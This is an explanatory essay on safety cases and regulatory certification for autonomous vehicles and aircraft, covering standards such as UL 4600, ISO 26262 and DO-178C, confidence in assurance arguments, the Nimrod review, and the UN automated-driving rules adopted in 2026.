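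For road vehicles, *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) notes that ISO 26262 already required a safety case, and that the newer UL 4600 standard prescribes what a case for an autonomous vehicle must contain. Under ISO 26262, developers can take credit for a driver's ability to control a failure, while UL 4600 covers vehicles with no driver to rely on. UL 4600, first issued in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, requires developers to work through long lists of hazards and common mistakes, have the case independently assessed, and measure in service whether its claims still hold. It sets no maximum crash rate or minimum test mileage. A company may still fail to act on a hazard it already knows about, as Uber's crash in Tempe showed.

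*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023) describes Waymo's approach, which sorts hazards into three layers: the vehicle's hardware and architecture, its driving behaviour, and its daily operation. The third layer matters because a case limited to the car would not have covered the remote agent who gave a wrong answer about a school bus. The paper describes only the method, and outsiders would need the evidence for a particular release to judge whether Waymo's argument succeeds.

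### Recording doubts and putting numbers on them

Some engineers use the word "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim. NCC Group's *Consistent Logical Automated Reasoning for Integrated System Software Assurance (CLARISSA)* (2024) presents Assurance 2.0, a method that includes defeaters in the safety case. For the underwater vehicle, one defeater would be "the model's average error is larger than the clearance". The engineers could answer it with a better model, change the claim by requiring 4 metres instead of 2, or accept the doubt and explain why. A reviewer can then see their choice and object to it.

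Multiplying an assessor's confidence in each claim gives the probability that all the claims are true only if the claims are independent. Suppose a case needs 20 claims to be true and an assessor is 95% sure of each. Multiplying gives 0.95²⁰, or 36%. But if the claims all depend on whether one simulator is accurate, they may be true or false together, and the probability could be as high as 95%. If exactly one claim is always false, but any of the 20 could be the false one, the probability is zero.

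The product also depends on how the authors draw the tree. If they split each claim in two and the assessor gives every half 95%, the product drops to 13%, although the evidence is the same. Leaving out a claim has the same effect as being certain of it, so a case that never mentions ships would score higher than one that discusses them carefully. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) showed that more sophisticated calculations could also give implausible results.

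Multiplication is more defensible for failure rates that engineers can measure. Hartsell and colleagues estimate how often a hazard gets past a series of safeguards, which they call barriers:

*rate of collisions* = *rate of threats* × *P*(barrier 1 fails) × *P*(barrier 2 fails) × …

The risk estimates rest on the stated assumption that no two barriers share a cause of failure. In about 600 simulated drives of a car, the estimates rose and fell with the actual collisions, though they were somewhat too high in the most dangerous conditions. This check was possible because the simulated car crashed about 0.8 times a minute. No similar experiment could show whether an assessor's 95% confidence in a claim was justified.

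The underwater vehicle does not fully meet the assumption that its safeguards share no cause of failure. It steers around obstacles and surfaces if one gets too close, but both safeguards could fail if the sonar misses a net.

### Keeping the case valid after a change

Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) stress in *Assured Autonomy* that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context and is not settled "once and for all". A software update, a new sensor or a different seabed can undermine a claim that used to be well supported.

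Meijer and colleagues' software records which claims depend on which designs, code and tests. If the team fits a new side-scan sonar, the software can list the claims that relied on images from the old one. The new sonar might also use more power, but the software may not list the battery goal unless somebody has recorded its connection to the sonar.

Most safety-case maintenance is less organised than this. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found it largely manual, costly and error-prone, and found that analyses tend to overestimate how much of a case a change affects. The paper proposes a "continuous" case that covers design, operation and later updates. If a monitor detects that an assumption has failed, or confidence in a goal falls below a threshold such as 0.95, the software reopens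 the goal. After an update, engineers sort the goals into valid, invalid and uncertain, and decide which evidence to produce again. The team has built only the design part so far, for an imagined robot that inspects a nuclear store.

Automation can already produce some of the evidence. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes a process that generates formal statements from requirements and links the proofs to the case. For another underwater vehicle, it produced evidence that the component enforcing safety limits can never deadlock, or reach a state with no possible next step. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't show that the component will make the right decisions.

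A dynamic safety case changes while the system is running. Hartsell and colleagues' method recalculates the risk during an underwater vehicle's mission. If the risk passes a set threshold, the case no longer counts the corresponding goal as met, and the vehicle can surface. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) treats numerical confidence as central to such cases, so the problems with those numbers affect the cases too. Dynamic cases also respond only to what someone chose to monitor. One would have helped with Waymo's school-bus fault only if it had included a claim about staying stopped and a way to detect violations.

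### Whether safety cases work

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that escaped fuel had most likely met a hot air duct, a danger present in the design for decades. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case between 2001 and 2005 that should have caught this danger. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open.

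Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and calling them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for risks. His review shows that a case can be completed and approved while a fatal hazard remains, but one disaster can't show how often this happens.

Research only partly shows how well reviewers catch flaws in safety cases. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined real safety arguments for *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006) and found faulty reasoning in them. *ACCESS* (2024) describes the evaluation of assurance cases as often informal, manual and prone to error. Studies of real cases can show that reviewers miss flaws, but not what share they catch, because nobody knows how many flaws a real case contains.

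*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners and safety experts, who generally found the cases useful for communicating about safety across disciplines. They complained about poor tools, poor integration with the rest of development and a shortage of experienced people. Nine interviews are a small sample, and a document can help people communicate without preventing any accidents. Comparing accident rates with and without safety cases would be better evidence, but serious accidents are rare, and industries that adopt safety cases usually change other practices too.

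In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that because of confirmation bias, people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to notice evidence that agrees with them and explain away the rest. People arguing that the underwater vehicle is safe, for example, might cite the three successful proofs and describe the fourth as a limitation of the method. Leveson would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead, as they do in hazard analysis.

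Supporters of safety cases reply that a good case already requires this. Writing defeaters makes the authors search for reasons they might be wrong, and an independent assessor has less to lose by finding some. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on people doing both jobs properly. Haddon-Cave criticised QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod case, for giving its approval without properly checking BAE Systems' work. Authors can also choose weak defeaters that they know how to answer.

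Language models may make the problem worse. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* studied whether such models can fill in argument patterns, using a dataset that includes the BlueROV2 case. If they can, a polished argument will no longer be a sign that anyone has thought hard about the hazards. Regulators could test their reviewers by planting known flaws in a safety case, such as a missing hazard or a proof about the wrong model, and counting how many the reviewers find.

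## Certification by regulators

A safety case has no legal force until an authority accepts it. The rules for accepting one were developed for software that people write line by line, and they are poorly suited to machine-learned components.

### Tracing every requirement to code and tests

Airliner software normally has to meet the DO-178C standard. The US standards body RTCA published it in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued the same text as ED-12C. The standard grades software from A to E by the worst effect a failure could have. Level A software, whose failure could bring down the aircraft, has to satisfy 71 objectives, while Level D software, whose failure would have only a minor effect, has to satisfy 26.

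Suppose an alarm must sound when an aircraft is below 500 feet and its landing gear is not locked. Engineers turn this into a detailed requirement that names the two sensor readings, and a programmer writes code to meet it. Testers write tests from the requirement, not from the code. The developer records the links between requirements, code and tests, so a reviewer can find the tests for any requirement and the reason for any line of code.

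At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The alarm needs three tests: it must sound when the aircraft is low with unlocked gear, and stay silent when the aircraft is high with unlocked gear or low with locked gear. If a line of code has still not run after all the tests, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line may not belong there. Reviewers use this check to find functions nobody asked for.

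ISO 26262 similarly links the grade of a hazard in a car to the rigor of the methods it calls for. Engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could keep control. A fault that brakes the car hard at motorway speed gets a high grade, which calls for more rigorous methods than the low grade given to a failed tail light.

A learned component breaks almost all of these links. If the requirement is to detect every pedestrian within 30 metres, nobody can divide it into detailed requirements about pixels or link it to particular numbers in the network. Checking which lines of code ran does not help, because every image runs the same lines. If the network has learned to ignore people who are pushing bicycles, there will be no unexecuted code to reveal the fault.

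ISO 26262 also deals with malfunctions, but a network that misses a pedestrian may be working as its developers trained it. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases. Developers following it look for conditions, such as low sun, in which a system without any fault performs inadequately, and try to reduce the number of hazardous situations they have not yet discovered. Uber's software in Tempe had a weakness of this kind, since it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever her label changed. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance on AI components, including their data, training, testing and monitoring after release. These documents help engineers argue that a system is safe when they can no longer trace the code, but they do not set a limit on missed pedestrians.

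### Three layers and a pilot's licence

Fisher and colleagues trace the wider problem to three assumptions behind current certification: the set of hazards is finite, engineers can identify all of them beforehand, and the set will not change during the system's life. They propose dividing an autonomous system's decisions into three layers so that regulators can treat each differently. In their example of flying, the Reactions layer corresponds to the autopilot, the Rules layer to the rules of the air, and the Principles layer to airmanship, the judgement a pilot uses when no rule fits.

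For an unmanned aircraft whose engine is failing, the division might look like this.

| Layer | What it does | How a regulator could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Keeps the aircraft level in gusty wind | Control analysis, simulation and flight tests |
| Rules | Gives way to other aircraft and stays out of closed airspace | Model checking of the decision program |
| Principles | Enters closed airspace if the only alternative is to come down on a crowd | Proof that it follows its stated priorities, and human review of those priorities |

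The scheme distinguishes deliberate rule-breaking from mistakes, which matters to an investigator. But it needs software with visible boundaries between the layers, which a single network that turns images into steering commands lacks. The system must also recognise that a situation is exceptional before it can apply its principles.

Fisher and colleagues also want regulators to write more precise requirements. One of their examples is automated air traffic control. A system could prevent conflicts between aircraft by grounding them all, so the regulator also has to state how much traffic the system must handle and how long a flight may wait for clearance.

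One proposal is to identify certification requirements by studying how people qualify for the same job. A trainee pilot passes written exams, flies with an instructor, flies alone, takes a flight test and later earns separate ratings for harder conditions. An autonomous system could similarly progress from simulation to a closed track, then to supervised trips in daylight, and only later to night and rain. California already does this in part by issuing separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial service.

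Staged tests limit the harm from a bad system, but a human driving exam is a poor model for those tests. At the human rate in Waymo's benchmark, a 15-mile driving test has about a 1 in 18,000 chance of including an injury crash. A driver who had injury crashes a hundred times as often would still complete more than 99% of such tests without one. Examiners accept such a short test because, as Sifakis notes, they take a person's other abilities for granted. Fisher and colleagues point out that regulators expect trained operators to behave professionally but never define what that means, and software needs a definition. A machine can at least take the test thousands of times, although each software update in effect creates a new system to test.

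Fisher and other researchers have also proposed systems that recheck their own certification. If a drone's motor weakened in flight, the drone would update its model of itself, run the proofs again and land if a required property no longer held. This could work for small models but may be too slow for larger ones, since checking one property of Dennis and colleagues' satellite controller took more than an hour. A system can check whether the conditions of its certificate still hold, but legally only a recognised body can issue a new one.

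### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The rules do not cover driver assistance (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said they rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

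The manufacturer must have a safety management system, meaning processes for finding, controlling and reviewing risks from development until the last vehicle leaves service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, describes periodic independent audits of this system, internal and external. At Uber, auditors could have asked before the Tempe crash who decided to remove the second operator and who had assessed the risk. However, an audited company can still make a bad decision, so the management system supports the evidence about the vehicle but cannot replace it.

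The safety case has to show that the automated driving system is free from unreasonable risk in its operational design domain. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that society would judge unacceptable in the context, but gives no numerical threshold. The UN texts also require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver.

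Nobody knows the crash rate of such drivers. Guidance proposed since the adoption, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, treats the phrase as a general concept. A manufacturer explains how it applies the comparison, either by modelling a reference driver or by assessing the system's behaviour, and no approach counts as better than another. This flexibility is realistic, but two companies could pass by meeting rather different standards.

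The rules also cover behaviour on the road. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and technology companies in the United States, quotes several of them in its comments to NHTSA, including that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions" and that after a collision the vehicle must remain stationary until a road safety agent directs it to move. Cruise's robotaxi, which pulled over with a woman trapped underneath, would have broken the second rule. The Alliance objects that in much of the United States such an agent may take a long time to arrive. This objection is fair for a minor scrape in a motorway lane, where staying put could cause a second crash.

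Test results count only if the test environment is credible. Manufacturers have to combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show how far the simulator can be relied on. The draft even covered the qualifications of individual staff who run the simulations. The Alliance calls this too prescriptive and wants authorities to judge the simulator by its outputs. Its argument is good where real data exist for comparison, as they did for the crash rate of Liu and colleagues' simulated human drivers. For rare events there may be no such data, so the skill of the people who built the model matters more.

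After release, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-related events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns. Each vehicle must also record safety data in a standard format that investigators can retrieve, so they rely less on what the company tells them.

Serious crashes are too rare to give an early warning, so the European Commission has studied near misses and risky behaviour as indicators. In October 2026 it presented results from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes in a large set of recorded human driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, meaning it would rank a random crash as riskier than a random normal drive about 88% of the time. The indicator is useful for comparing fleets, but much less so for predicting a particular crash, because normal drives far outnumber crashes.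 It would also have missed Waymo's school-bus violations, which didn't involve following too closely.

The drafters are already working on amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. The UK found basic gaps in Regulation 185: some requirements have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. It also suggested new requirements for how a vehicle should perform when it does not get the remote help it expects, as happened to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut. Japan wants the group to consider whether programs that use a single AI model for the whole driving task need their own provisions, because it is hard to reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of a crash.

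How to approve software updates is also unresolved. According to one paper before the UN group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, retraining a model creates a new version, which the manufacturer must verify and validate again. A Dutch proposal would instead regulate the organisation's process for managing AI, partly to avoid a new approval for every update. Frequent approvals would delay repairs as well as new features. But a change that looks routine can affect a rule in another part of the system, as when Waymo's August 2025 release affected a rule for school buses.

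### Two agreements and two kinds of recognition

Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement based on type approval, in which an authority approves a design before the manufacturer sells it. Countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) would have the EU support both texts. It explains that a qualified majority can adopt a regulation under the 1958 agreement, and that the regulation then binds parties that do not opt out.

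The regulation is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted a shorter wait, of roughly a month.

The global technical regulation falls under a 1998 agreement, which suits countries such as the United States that do not use type approval. Parties adopt a text by consensus, and it then becomes a template for national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start its own process for incorporating all or part of the text, and must give written notice if it decides it cannot. Parties may set stricter rules. The agreement does not oblige one country to accept another's approval, so a car approved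 in Germany under Regulation 185 would still have to meet American and Chinese rules.

Mutual recognition saves manufacturers from repeating the same assessment, but it makes every country depend on the most lenient authority. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that when Switzerland asked during the drafting which authorities had to meet the competence requirements, the UK replied that only the authority granting an approval did. The countries that accept the approval have to trust that authority's judgement. Trusting it is fairly safe for a headlamp, because any laboratory can repeat the test, but riskier for a safety case, because two competent reviewers can disagree about it. Recognition covers the vehicle but not the service, so cities and national governments can still decide where a robotaxi may carry passengers.

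### The same questions in four systems

National rules differ most in who makes the decision and when.

| System | Who judges | Before or after release | Standard | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The transport secretary, after technical approval | Before, then in use | Careful and competent human drivers | Approval evidence, then operating data |
| United States | The manufacturer, with NHTSA able to act later | Mostly after | Federal vehicle standards, and no unreasonable risk from defects | The company's own tests, then crash reports and investigations |
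| China, GB 44721-2026 | Government authorities | Before, then in use | "Qualified and attentive human driver" | Safety case, checks on the manufacturer and conformity tests |
| European aviation | The EU's aviation safety agency | Before, then in use | Acceptable failure rates that depend on the consequences | Design, data and training records, and tests |

In the UK, once a vehicle has technical approval, the government must also authorise it as self-driving. Authorisation makes a named company responsible for how the vehicle drives. A service with no driver on board also needs a licensed operator. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to inform the technical requirements, while the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers licensing and the regulation of vehicles in use. The government still has to write much of the detailed legislation.

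During the UK's long debate over a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted on three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Some respondents thought all three were too low. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the safety of a careful and competent driver. This standard could delay a service that is already safer than the average driver.

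American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Each standard has to be objective enough for a company to determine whether it complies. NHTSA can investigate and demand a recall if a vehicle is dangerous. No federal standard yet covers how well an automated driving system drives, so a company whose car meets the existing standards can put it on the road without federal approval of its software, although states such as California require permits.

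Representative Bob Latta's SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace differing state rules with a federal framework. In July, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and emergency crews, and it plans to take comments until July 2027. It has also studied how 81 existing safety standards could apply to automated vehicles. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its law, but expects the text to influence what American regulators regard as credible evidence.

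China is a party to the 1998 agreement and has based its own mandatory standard on the UN draft, adding more detailed provisions. The standard covers level 3 and level 4 systems and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. News18a's *China Unveils First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that it combines the human comparison with a ban on unreasonable safety risks. IGARR's *China* (2026) describes an assessment that combines a safety case with conformity tests. Some requirements are specific enough for an inspector to test directly, which is much harder with a phrase like "competent and careful". For example, if the human in a level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes, try to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic, and switch on its hazard lights. It may stop in its own lane only if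 a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

Aviation regulators set the strictest numerical safety targets and allow machine learning the least freedom. For a large airliner, a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The EU Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers machine-learning components that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more independent systems for later. Under this guidance, developers define the conditions in which the component will work, show that the data cover those conditions, and train and verify the model. They then install it on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because converting a model to run on different hardware can change its results. The guidance assumes that the model does not keep learning in flight.

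SAE and EUROCAE began work in 2019 on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to give developers an accepted way of meeting such expectations. The standard focuses on models trained before they enter service and still applies DO-178C to the ordinary software around them. It would suit a network like TaxiNet if a pilot were watching the taxiway, but it would not by itself settle how to certify an aircraft with no pilot to correct the network's mistakes.

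### Where the EU AI Act fits

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. Most of them do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which already have their own approval laws, but the European Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. A robotaxi maker in Europe will therefore deal mainly with vehicle type approval, where an existing Commission rule combines performance tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

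A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk AI built into products to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The delay changes little for carmakers and aircraft makers because the duties did not bind them directly.

Many warehouse and care robots count as machinery. The 2024 Act applied directly to a machine's learned safety component if the machine needed an outside assessment. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to remove machinery from the Act's direct scope and let the Commission add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation. That regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and already requires an outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, so robot makers cannot wait until 2028.

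### Safety cases or fixed tests

A fixed test is the same for every company, and its result does not depend on how persuasively an engineer writes. For example, NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking required cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. A manufacturer can run the test itself, and a regulator who suspects cheating can repeat it.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation makes a strong case that the UN approach lacks this certainty. It asks how many "reasonably foreseeable" situations a safety case must cover, and warns that without an answer the number of tests has no limit. It doubts that any government has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft requires, and notes that the draft sets no deadline for a decision and provides no way to appeal. American companies also fear that lawyers will use their internal safety analyses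 against them in court. Engineers who expect this may record fewer of their doubts, which would defeat much of the purpose of a safety case.

But the Alliance's own interim solution relies on the absence of unreasonable risk, which is no easier to measure than careful driving. The Alliance also quotes NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards "do not yet exist". If so, regulators cannot yet write a complete set of fixed tests either, and insisting on one would leave the decision to the manufacturer until the tests exist.

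Fixed tests also encourage companies to build for the test. For example, InterFuser, which crashed at 360 metres, would have passed a published lane-change test at 320 or 400 metres. No track test would have revealed the error of the Waymo remote agent who gave the wrong answer about a school bus. A safety case can cover remote staff, maintenance and updates, and it allows for designs that test writers did not foresee.

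The Alliance argues that regulating a company's processes does not guarantee a minimum level of safety. This is true in principle, but process rules have achieved a lot in aviation. Nobody can test software for a billion hours, so DO-178C regulates how developers specify, write and check it, and airliners have become extremely safe under these rules. Aviation's record supports safety cases less than it seems to, because DO-178C's rules are detailed, long-established and designed for code that reviewers can read.

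Regulators can combine safety cases with tests, as China's standard and the EU's existing rule do. The UN texts also let an authority run its own confirmatory tests. Making those tests compulsory for known hazards, such as stopped school buses, people trapped under the car and police directing traffic, would set a minimum for every safety case. The authority could draw the distances, speeds and lighting at random after the company has submitted its software, so that nobody could prepare for particular values. If a car passed 300 such tests of one hazard without a failure, the authority could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of situations drawn in the same way. A 1% failure rate would still be too high for a car that meets school buses every day, so the company would have to show through its safety case and operating data that the true rate is far lower.
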